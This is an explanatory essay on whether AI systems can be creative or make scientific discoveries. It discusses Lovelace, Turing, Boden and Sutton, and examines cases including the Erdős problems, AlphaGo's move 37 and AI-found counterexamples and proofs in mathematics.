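# The objection that AI systems cannot be creative or do real science

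## What the objection says and what it means by "creative"

One of the oldest objections to artificial intelligence is that machines cannot be creative. On this view, a computer can only rearrange what people have already made, so it cannot produce a truly new idea in art, mathematics or science. The classic statement of the objection is in *Notes by the Translator* (1843) by the mathematician Ada Lovelace, and Alan Turing (1950), a founder of computer science, wrote the classic reply. The objection has gained practical importance since 2024 because critics now use it to dispute forecasts that AI will soon speed up research and transform the economy.

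### The reply to the "compressed 21st century"

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called "Machines of Loving Grace". Its main prediction is that AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century" (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). In a later essay he describes a "country of geniuses in a data center" that could be only one to two years away (Fortune, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimates that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

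Forecasts like these depend on AI producing new ideas as well as taking over existing work. A laboratory can hand its paperwork and literature searches to a machine and get more done each week, but its progress still depends on how often somebody has an idea worth testing. Compressing a century of progress into a decade would require most of the ideas people would have had by 2100 within the next few years, and Amodei expects machines to supply them. If machines cannot, research will speed up only until it runs short of human ideas.

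Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, predicts that shortage in *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025). He expects "a country of yes-men on servers" and bases this partly on his own career. At school he could guess what the examiners would ask, but as a doctoral student he found that he could invent only minor variations on what was already in books. He concludes that great scientists are not just better students, because their work is to doubt what they learned, as Copernicus did when he put the sun at the centre. He argues that the tests developers use to measure AI contain hard questions with known answers, so a high score shows only that a model is a good student. Large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, mostly do what he calls "manifold filling", which means filling in the gaps between things people already know.

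One person's memory of graduate school is weak evidence about machines. The point about tests is stronger, because a question with a known answer cannot show whether a model would think of a question nobody has asked. It applies less well to the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, which people had posed but not answered. Wolf had expected something like this. In a postscript, he predicts that AI will soon produce a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' but says this would not count as a paradigm shift.

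His claim is also conditional. He expects yes-men "if we just continue on current trends", and he suggests a benchmark that could prove him wrong. It would take a recent discovery that a model cannot know about and test whether the model starts asking the right questions. His proposal suggests that he doesn't think machines are incapable in principle.

### Lovelace, Turing and the word "originate"

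Lovelace was writing about one machine, the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. Nobody ever built it. Her famous sentence comes near the start of Note G, the last of her notes, where she warns against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She observes that people tend to overrate a new subject at first, then undervalue it when they discover their mistake. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything," she writes, and adds that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow an analysis, but it had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

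The rest of her notes are less dismissive of the engine. She thought it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in its terms. She saw that people could give it arbitrary laws and get results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", although she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. Directly after the famous passage, she predicted that the engine would affect science indirectly, because putting mathematics into a form it could handle would lead people to understand the mathematics in new ways. So she accepted that the machine's results could be new to people, but denied that the machine would originate them.

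Turing took the sentence up a century later and tried out two paraphrases. In the first, a machine can "never do anything really new". He replied that nobody can be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He preferred the second, that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer it directly. Machines often surprised him, because he would hurriedly calculate what one was going to do, get it wrong, and be astonished by the result. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to the false assumption that anyone who knows a set of facts immediately sees everything that follows from them. People do not, so working out the consequences can tell them something new.

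Turing gives his other reply at the end of his paper. He suggests that engineers could build a simple "child machine" and teach it, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would use rewards to make behaviour more likely to recur and punishments to make it less likely, but would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. Turing remarks that it seems strange to say such a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

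The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, argues that the talk of surprise lost Lovelace's point. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may surprise nobody. Turing's own surprises were trivial and came from careless arithmetic. Other surprises make people revise their understanding of a subject, but the people may be doing all the revising. She reads move 37, a celebrated move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo, in this way. In her account, an agent must be able to question the rules it works under to originate something, whereas a pupil who has mastered long division only applies them. The agent must also understand others' expectations well enough to challenge them and still be intelligible. She therefore reverses Turing's question and asks whether we can surprise computers.

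She is right that surprise is a poor stand-in for originality, but her replacement treats two separate conditions as one. She says that an artist has originated something only if the work has a future, meaning that other people take it up, which anyone can check by waiting. She also requires an effort of interpretation from whoever made the work, and waiting won't reveal whether they made it. An AI result that a whole field adopted and built on would meet the first condition but might still fail the second.

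### Kinds of creativity

Delacroix borrows the contrast between following rules and changing them from the philosopher Margaret Boden, whose definitions most of this debate relies on. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. Novelty alone is easy to achieve, since even a random string of letters has it. She also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Forecasts of faster science depend on ideas that are new in history. The BACON programs, which a group at Carnegie Mellon began developing in the 1970s, worked out Boyle's law and Kepler's third law from old experimental data, but this did not advance physics because both laws were already known.

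Boden describes three ways in which new ideas arise:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey did this when he described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploratory creativity** searches within an accepted set of rules. Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, compares it to a driver who turns off the motorway to see where a small road leads. The village at the end was on the map all along, but the driver had never noticed it.
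- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules, so that people can think things they could not think before. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

No sharp line divides exploring from transforming. Any rule change, however small, makes something newly possible, and somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. A critic who says that AI has never transformed a field is therefore partly judging how important its changes were, and can always demand a more important one.

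Boden wrote in 2009 that combining ideas was the hardest kind of creativity for a computer. A program can combine ideas endlessly, but very few of the combinations are interesting, and picking those out takes an adult's knowledge of the world. Training on a large part of the web has since given LLMs much of that knowledge, but that doesn't mean they pick well.

Hassabis uses a different scale with three tiers: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) recounts that he set it out at an MIT panel in 2023. Uzwyshyn explains that an interpolating system stays within its existing data, an extrapolating one searches beyond familiar patterns but keeps to the rules of its domain, and an inventing one leaves known territory altogether. Hassabis also described to Semafor what he calls the Einstein test, which is whether a model with only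 the evidence Einstein had could arrive at relativity. The article's answer for today's models is "probably not". He told CMSWire that general intelligence has to include coming up with a breakthrough conjecture as well as solving one.

Hassabis's tiers do not match Boden's kinds exactly. He grades an idea by its distance from what is already known, while she sorts ideas by how they came about. Joining two remote fields is only combination in her sense, but the result may be far from anything in the data. A person can also accept the objection as a description of present systems and still make the forecast, as Hassabis does, if they expect researchers to find the missing ability soon.

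### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Machines only recombine what people have already made.
2. Recombination is not origination, meaning the production of an idea that is more than a rearrangement of existing ones.
3. Real science needs origination.

Therefore machines cannot do real science.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The argument works only if both premises are true under the same reading of "recombine". If the word covers any rearrangement of words and symbols, premise 1 is true of every LLM, but it is equally true of Einstein, who wrote in ordinary German and familiar mathematics, so premise 2 fails. If it covers only joining whole ideas more or less unchanged, premise 2 seems more plausible, but premise 1 becomes a factual claim about what machines do and needs evidence.

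Even on the narrow reading, premise 2 fits the history of science badly. Harvey's pump and the Bohr–Rutherford model of the atom as a small solar system are both combinations. In *Three Types of Creativity*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy calls combination a powerful tool in mathematics and gives the proof of the Poincaré conjecture as an example. The proof used equations resembling those for heat flow to settle a question about shapes.

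O'Reilly's *AI and the Structure of Scientific Revolutions* restates Wolf's argument as the claim that models just combine old ideas, and lists Copernicus, relativity and the gene-editing technique CRISPR as discoveries that go far beyond recombination. CRISPR is an awkward example because, by Wolf's own account, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed a new use for a known bacterial defence system. Relativity is a mixed case, since Einstein reconciled a principle from mechanics with one from the theory of electromagnetism by giving up the assumption that all observers share the same time. Wolf does not hold premise 2. His example of an Einstein-level result in mathematics is the discovery of connections between fields that nobody had related before, and he complains that LLMs have not made such connections.

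A defender of the premise can reply that combining the two ideas was the easy part. Harvey could have compared the heart to many things, and his achievement was to see that a pump was the right comparison and to argue for it. This is a fair description of discovery, but a defender who accepts it can no longer claim that recombination and origination exclude each other. The defender can still claim that people, unlike machines, can tell a fruitful combination from a useless one.

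Premise 3 is too strong. Boden holds that chemists and physicists spend nearly all their time exploring, and that even Crick and Watson mostly explored spaces that rarer transformations had opened. Du Sautoy credits her with saying that exploration makes up 97 per cent of human creativity, a figure that should probably be read as "nearly all". Wolf agrees that paradigm shifts are rare, perhaps one or two a year, but thinks they account for most progress and that the rest is "mostly noise", though he offers no measurement of this. If he is wrong that the rest is mostly noise, machines that only explore could still speed up science a great deal.

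Recent academic versions of the objection are narrower. The van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning*, a summary of a white paper from a Cambridge research group, grants that AI models can recombine ideas and search deeply for solutions to a defined problem. The group claims that models struggle to revise the problem itself because of how developers train them. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) surveyed methods for getting research ideas out of LLMs and placed most of them at the combinational or exploratory level. They assigned the levels largely by how each method works and say the levels reflect tendencies rather than guaranteed outcomes, so the survey is weak evidence about what the methods can produce.

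### Claims about the product and claims about the producer

People who deny that computers can be creative may mean that no computer will generate anything that looks like creative work, or that a computer would not "really" be creative whatever it generated. Boden lists the usual grounds for the second claim: the creativity belongs to the programmer, the machine has no consciousness or values with which to judge its work, and art is communication between human beings. People who argue this way accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the machine's theories might be as ground-breaking as Einstein's. Boden regards the first claim as a factual matter and the second as a philosophical one with no clear answer.

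Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, draw the same distinction between "functionalist" creativity, which an observer can judge from the output, and "ontological" creativity, which depends on the process and the person behind it. They think LLM agents, programs in which an LLM chooses actions and uses tools, have functionalist creativity, though not in its highest forms. They think agents lack ontological creativity because they have no interest of their own in a task, no lasting learning from experience and no intentions. Their example of functionalist creativity without the ontological kind is nature, which produces shells and landscapes that people find new and beautiful but that no one intended.

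Economic and scientific forecasts depend on the product. If an AI system proposes a molecule that cures a disease, patients recover whether or not the system understood anything, and the cure counts towards Amodei's compressed century. Facts about the producer matter to the forecast only through their effect on the product. Perhaps some discoveries require curiosity, and a machine without it will never make them; Franceschelli and Musolesi cite psychological work that links people's interest in a task to more creative solutions. But a claim about what such a machine will never discover is still a prediction about the product, and people can test it by looking at what machines discover.

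Whether a work is creative is a separate question from who deserves credit for it. Who signs a paper, receives a prize or answers for a mistake depends on intention and responsibility as well as the quality of the work. In patent law, for example, an invention must be useful, new and not obvious to a skilled person, and all three are tests of the product. Boden reports that a chip design by an AI program earned a patent in the 1980s. Passing those tests did not settle whether the program, its programmer or its user deserved the credit.

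### How developers train a model, and what a verifier does

Premise 1 depends on how the machines work. Developers usually train an LLM in two stages. In the first, they give it a vast amount of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and have it predict which token comes next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The first stage makes the model's writing more like what people have written, and the charge of recombination would be strongest if training stopped there.

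The later stage usually includes reinforcement learning, a later form of Turing's rewards and punishments. The model tries answers, something scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from people's ratings or from a verifier, which is anything that can tell a good output from a bad one. Verifiers include the rules of a game, which determine who won, laboratory experiments, and Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof.

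Training with a verifier rewards any answer that passes, even a proof no mathematician would have thought of, so it can move a model away from its human sources. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that an LLM remains a probabilistic model of human language and cannot choose a step that breaks with existing understanding, but they make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns. Developers now routinely train models with verifiers, so the exception may cover most of the systems in dispute.

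Verifiers differ in speed and in what they can check. A computer can score a game of Go instantly, while a clinical trial takes years. Nobody has a quick way to test the ability Wolf cares about most, which is asking questions that turn out to be worth asking. Scientists often need decades to agree on whether a question was worth asking.

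## Whether machines only recombine: copying, search and AlphaGo's move 37

Critics who say that machines only recombine what people have already made can mean several things. Some mean that a model copies its answers from its training data. Others mean that it imitates, so anything good in its output comes from its examples, or that it merely searches through possibilities until something works. Each charge needs different evidence, because a system that never copies might still only search.

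### Copying

Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left behind more than a thousand problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, reported what the company's model GPT-5 had turned up on ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, a change of wording that eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about. Demis Hassabis called it embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised, as Nusca (2025) recounts in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult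 math problems?*

The episode is weak evidence that models secretly copy, since GPT-5 had pointed to the papers. People announced a successful literature search as a discovery. They could do so because "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally knew of no solution.

Google DeepMind ran into a harder case two months later. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the 700 Erdős problems then marked open to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini model. This produced 13 correct answers to the questions Erdős had meant to ask. For five of these, Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature. Another five seemed at least partly new. For the other three, Aletheia worked out a solution, and the researchers later found that someone had already solved the problem. One of those three was a variant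 of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered another, and its authors seem not to have known that they had solved an Erdős problem.

The researchers read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not taken these three solutions directly from the literature. They could not rule out that it had absorbed them during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". They had counted nine new solutions before they finished checking what others had published.

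Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders currently cannot tell reasoning from unattributed retrieval. A lemma from a model is evidence of plagiarism if the training data contain a near-duplicate and of reasoning if they don't, but none of the major commercial developers publishes its data. Even a search of the data might miss the source, which could be in another language or use different terms. Researchers also rarely publish their full exchange with the model, so readers cannot tell whether the key idea came from a prompt. Mossel describes how credit can get lost without anyone lying, as when a user asks whether a result is known, the model replies that it could not find it by searching, and the user declares it new.

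He wants anyone who credits a discovery to an AI system to publish the training code, the training data, the model and the complete transcript. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models. He also suggests comparing how well a model answers questions about old results and about results that people derived too recently for the model to have retrieved them.

Mossel is right that one impressive output cannot rule out copying. But copying requires a source, and the existence of one becomes less plausible as more specialists look for it and fail. An answer to a minor Erdős problem can easily go unnoticed in an old paper. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they studied had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty, and that none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself. An answer to a question a whole field had worked on for decades would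 be much harder to overlook.

Harder problems are therefore a better test. For the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 interesting and difficult mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, scored 3%, or about two problems. Copying is less likely to explain successes of this kind, although there were few of them.

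### Imitation

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, makes a more general argument that does not depend on finding a source. In *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a talk he recorded in 2026, he starts from an old joke about a reviewer who calls a piece of research novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton thinks this describes any system trained only to reproduce examples, an approach known as supervised learning. Such a system makes each choice partly at random. He argues that its output is never good and novel at once, because the good parts follow data that people made good and the novel parts are random departures from it.

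The missing process, he says, is to generate varied possibilities, evaluate them, and keep the best. Evolution, science and reinforcement learning all work this way. A system trained only on examples can generate varied possibilities but cannot evaluate them. He exempts AlphaGo, the coding agent Claude Code and several other systems, which he says have found things both novel and good. He also accepts that developers have extended some language models beyond imitation. So he objects to one method of training. He ends by calling on researchers to automate discovery.

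The weak point in Sutton's argument is his assumption that whatever does not come from the data must be random. A program that has learned addition from examples can correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in them, and not by chance. AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor and one of the systems Sutton exempts from his argument, learned mainly from known structures. He could fairly reply that applying a learned pattern to a new case is a modest kind of novelty, but that would replace "never both" with a question of how far learned patterns apply to new cases.

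Suppose, though, that a model is nearly as bad as he describes, and that only one in 10,000 attempts at a problem yields a valid new result. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 50,000 attempts this is about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.3%. A model that is wrong 99.99% of the time would therefore almost certainly solve the problem in 50,000 attempts, provided that a verifier checks every attempt and makes no mistakes.

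The valid attempt was already new and correct before it was checked, so the verifier only made it possible to tell that attempt from the others, which is the step Sutton says is missing. A critic who accepts that the model has a small chance of producing a new result has accepted that search can find it. The premise about recombination must therefore be strong enough to make that chance zero, however many attempts the model makes, perhaps because the result needs an idea that the model would never write down.

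Without a verifier, the same 50,000 attempts are close to useless, because only about five are valid and a person who spent an hour on each would need about 25 years of full-time work to read them all. A verifier that wrongly passes one bad attempt in 1,000 is not much better, because it lets through about 50 bad results along with the five good ones.

The Erdős project had this trouble. Aletheia's verifier, which checked arguments in ordinary language, cut the 700 problems to 212 with possibly correct answers. Of the 200 answers that people could grade clearly, 137 were fundamentally flawed and another 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading of the problem, often a trivial one, which left the 13. The slowest part of the work was checking whether the answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended question, neither of which Lean can do.

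Researchers can study imitation more directly by controlling what a model learns from and checking whether it produces anything beyond that. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, using an idea from statistics. A birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on her list only once should expect to find more, while one who has seen each species fifty times has probably found them all. Similarly, if a training set is full of facts that appear only once, many other facts are probably missing from it. A model whose probabilities match the data should then give more weight to statements it has never seen.

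Some of those unseen statements are true and some are false, so the researchers predicted that discoveries would increase together with hallucinations, which are false statements the model makes up. If each candidate statement has probability *p* of being true given the data, the model should produce *p*/(1 − *p*) discoveries for every hallucination. This ratio is lower for more speculative science, falling from one discovery per hallucination at *p* = 1/2 to one for every nine hallucinations at *p* = 1/10.

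They tested this on two downloadable models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In one task, a model was given a material's elements, its required properties and a description of its crystal structure, and had to produce the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. In the other task, a model had to propose a single change to a 200-base stretch of DNA that would produce a specified level of activity in three types of human cell. The researchers built training sets of equal size in which the share of once-only examples ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A material counted as once-only if no other example used the same set of elements.

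Correct answers rose steadily with that share, for both tasks and both models, whether a model had one try or sixteen. Hallucinations in the materials task also rose. The effect persisted when the researchers held the number of different element sets fixed, so variety alone did not explain it. The effect disappeared when they trained a model on the same examples three or five times, which made the model's probabilities less accurate.

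When the models had only one try, the researchers switched off random sampling. Some answers were therefore correct, absent from the training examples and not the result of a random choice, which is hard to reconcile with "never both". Developers had already put both models through some reinforcement learning, however, so the test is not a pure one. The novelty was also small. In the materials task, the models were given the elements and had to find only their proportions, and an answer counted only if it matched one that scientists had already recorded. In Boden's terms, the ideas were new to the models but not new in history.

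### Search and move 37

AlphaGo's move 37 is the most famous counterexample to the charge that machines only imitate, and the one critics most often attribute to mere search. AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to control more territory than their opponent. The board has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible configurations, so no computer can examine them all.

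AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow its search, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. The developers first trained its policy network on thousands of expert games to predict which moves a strong human would choose. Then they had AlphaGo play against versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to favour moves that led to wins. The value network learned to predict the winner from a given position. During a match, the policy network suggested which moves to examine first, the program looked ahead at possible continuations, and the value network scored many of the resulting positions. A move that the policy network rated as unlikely could rise in the ranking if the positions it led to scored well.

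Move 37 of the second game was an example. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played it about one time in 10,000, so a program that only imitated experts would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo chose it because the move scored better than the usual human moves when the program looked ahead, and that score depended on what the program had learned from games against itself. One match commentator checked his screens for a mistake before saying he thought the move was original. Lee said he had taken AlphaGo for a machine that merely calculated probabilities, but after seeing this move he decided that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

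The odds show only that the move was unusual. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Hassabis, like Boden, asks for more than novelty, saying that a creative move must also work. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game helped him to his only win of the match, and Google gives the same odds for it, one in 10,000. Both machines and people can therefore find improbable but effective moves.

Later and stronger Go programs rate move 37 as a good move but not the only good one, and their estimate of who was winning hardly changes when AlphaGo plays it. Lee's reply was also sound. This casts doubt on Google DeepMind's description of the move as pivotal and Hassabis's description of it as decisive. The better case for AlphaGo is that it played well in a way that experts had ruled out. One good move can illustrate this, but the 4–1 result is much stronger evidence. Experts' first impressions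 were unreliable throughout the match. Chagnon's *Flesh, Blood, and Ego* describes how analysts took several of AlphaGo's moves in the fifth game for errors, and some of the audience laughed, before it won.

Later programs also weaken the objection that AlphaGo merely searched. KataGo, a Go program that learned from self-play, gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before it looks ahead. With enough training, a network can pick out the move as a natural candidate, much as a good move "feels right" to a professional. AlphaGo did not try every possibility, since there were far too many. It used learned judgement to decide which ones to examine, as Lee did, and as a chemist does when choosing which compound to make next.

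If recombination means joining whole ideas that people already had, AlphaGo did more than recombine, because part of what it knew about Go came from games that no person had played. Its successor, AlphaZero, is a clearer example because it began with only the rules and used no human games. These systems show that a machine can do more than rearrange human work, though not that every LLM can.

Move 37 is still what Boden calls exploration, because it was always legal. Somebody could object that Go players follow conventions as well as rules, and that AlphaGo overturned some of the conventions. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in 2015, says its style freed human players from tradition. Players have since changed their opening sequences, and some old ones have largely disappeared. But Fan Hui is describing AlphaGo's play in general, and the new openings owe a great deal to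 years of practice with later programs, so little of the change can be attributed to move 37.

Even a Go player who discards every convention keeps the rules and the aim of winning. Chagnon observes that clear rules and a clear objective make games so suitable for machine learning. AlphaGo could play millions of positions and find out which ones led to a win because the rules of Go already define winning. Researchers often have to work out for themselves what would count as success, and move 37 is not evidence about whether a machine could do that.

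## Whether AI proofs in mathematics contain new ideas

Unlike a Go move, a proof can introduce new objects and a theory built around them, so a system that only searches with existing tools might fail in mathematics even though AlphaGo succeeded at Go. AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, and mathematicians have examined one of these results, the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, especially closely. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter version of the argument, with separate comments by all nine contributors.

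### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives a little under 2*n* pairs, but Erdős found a spacing that gives more. By Pythagoras, two points on the unit grid that are *a* steps apart in one direction and *b* in the other have a squared distance of *a*² + *b*². Some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², and 1,105 has four such sums. A large grid therefore contains many pairs at a distance of √1,105, and shrinking the grid by that factor makes those distances equal to 1.

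With the best choice of number, this gives about *n*<sup>1 + *c*/log log *n*</sup> unit distances, where *c* is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks very slowly towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the maximum is *n*<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, was about *n*<sup>4/3</sup>. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

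In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve the presentation.

The construction generalises Erdős's grid. If each grid point stands for a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, the grid belongs to a number field, a system of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. This field has degree 2 because two numbers, 1 and *i*, are enough to build every number in it. A field of degree 100 needs 100 such numbers. Its whole numbers behave like a regular grid in 100 dimensions, but each is still a single complex number, so one can plot them in the plane, like a shadow of the larger grid.

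The natural next step is to choose one such field and take larger and larger pieces of its grid. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that this only recovers Erdős's bound whichever field is used, so someone who tried it would see no reason to continue. The AI proof instead fixes the size of the piece and lets the field's degree grow without limit.

The change helps because of how primes split. In Erdős's grid, the extra sums of two squares come from primes that factorise, as 5 factorises into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). More sums require larger primes, which need a larger grid. In a suitable sequence of fields, a single prime such as 101 splits into more and more factors as the degree rises, so the number of unit-length steps multiplies without larger primes.

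If *f* is half the degree, there are then at most *A*<sup>*f*</sup> points and at least ½*B*<sup>*f*</sup> unit distances, where *A* and *B* are fixed and *B* is larger. For large *f*, *n* points therefore have at least roughly *n*<sup>log *B* / log *A*</sup> unit distances. Since log *B* / log *A* is a fixed amount above 1, this gives *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> unit distances for some fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large *n*. In the mathematicians' explicit version, ε is about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, so *n* would need about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> digits before the factor *n*<sup>ε</sup> reached 2. The conjecture is still false, because it required the extra exponent to shrink to zero as *n* grows.

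Most of the ingredients of the AI argument already existed. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of fields that stay manageable as the degree rises, and other mathematicians had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues identify the growing degree as a new ingredient.

### The mathematicians' verdicts

Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit. He concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them through. He had read the model's written reasoning, most of which is an attempt to build a counterexample to a conjecture that experts widely believed. The reasoning moves quickly through ideas from many areas, then becomes methodical once it reaches the crucial one.

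Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes that if a group with the same expertise had been asked a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI proof. She notes that the AI paper did not cite closely related work. Readers would assume that a human author who left it out had not known about it, but the model is in some sense "familiar" with all of it. She adds that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

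Thomas Bloom, whose website lists Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the answer because four unlikely conditions had to be met at once. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough of the relevant theory to finish. He thinks some people in the field may be a little disappointed that the argument introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

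Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often leads nowhere. He warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

Wood's imagined group already meets two of Bloom's four conditions, since somebody has told its members to look for a counterexample and has chosen people with the right knowledge. Tsimerman's attempt is the closest thing to a test of her claim, and it failed, although he worked on the problem only briefly. The mathematicians largely agree that the proof used old tools in a new way. A critic can fairly call that recombination, but can't then claim that recombination cannot produce real mathematics, because the proof settled an 80-year-old problem and Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*,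 one of the field's leading journals.

### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting [his] world view" and was relieved to learn the next day that the model had disproved it. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he does not say that this is what happened.

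He then proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose that an expert who receives a hint of *k* bits, each worth one yes-or-no choice, can reconstruct the proof in time *t*. An expert without the hint could try all 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible hints, so Gowers takes 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t* as a rough measure of difficulty. A 10-bit hint contributes about a thousand to this total and a 30-bit hint about a billion. For the unit distance problem the hints might run as follows:

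1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the construction that Erdős already had.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes small.

The first hint takes one bit to write down but is worth more than that, because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Sawin suggested the third hint and thought an expert would probably still need more help after it. Even so, Gowers guesses the whole list of hints is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of distinct distances among *n* points, a closely related Erdős problem, would need a much longer one. He calls all this wild speculation.

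On this approach, the gap between people and machines is a matter of degree. Gowers doubts that anyone will find a mathematical ability that AI lacks in principle, though people may still find some proofs more efficiently. The measure is less useful for deciding whether an idea is original, because a long series of routine hints could outweigh one astonishing hint unless the measure also counts surprise, as Gowers thinks it should. He gives no figure for either proof. He predicts that AI will soon solve many problems that are "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight".

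### The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs

By August 2026 the objection had narrowed. Schneier and Rafi (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, sort AI's mathematical successes into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. They accept that choosing a direction and spotting a connection are forms of creativity. They had not seen an AI system develop "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem, but they expect that to change, probably "sooner rather than later".

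The Riemann hypothesis looked like a good test of whether an AI proof could contain new ideas. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. If true, this would tightly limit how far the number of primes below any point can stray from the standard estimate. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March 2026, in an interview Patel published as *Terence Tao*, that mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas.

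On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists have since worked through it. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one did not. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof therefore does not refute Schneier and Rafi's claim.

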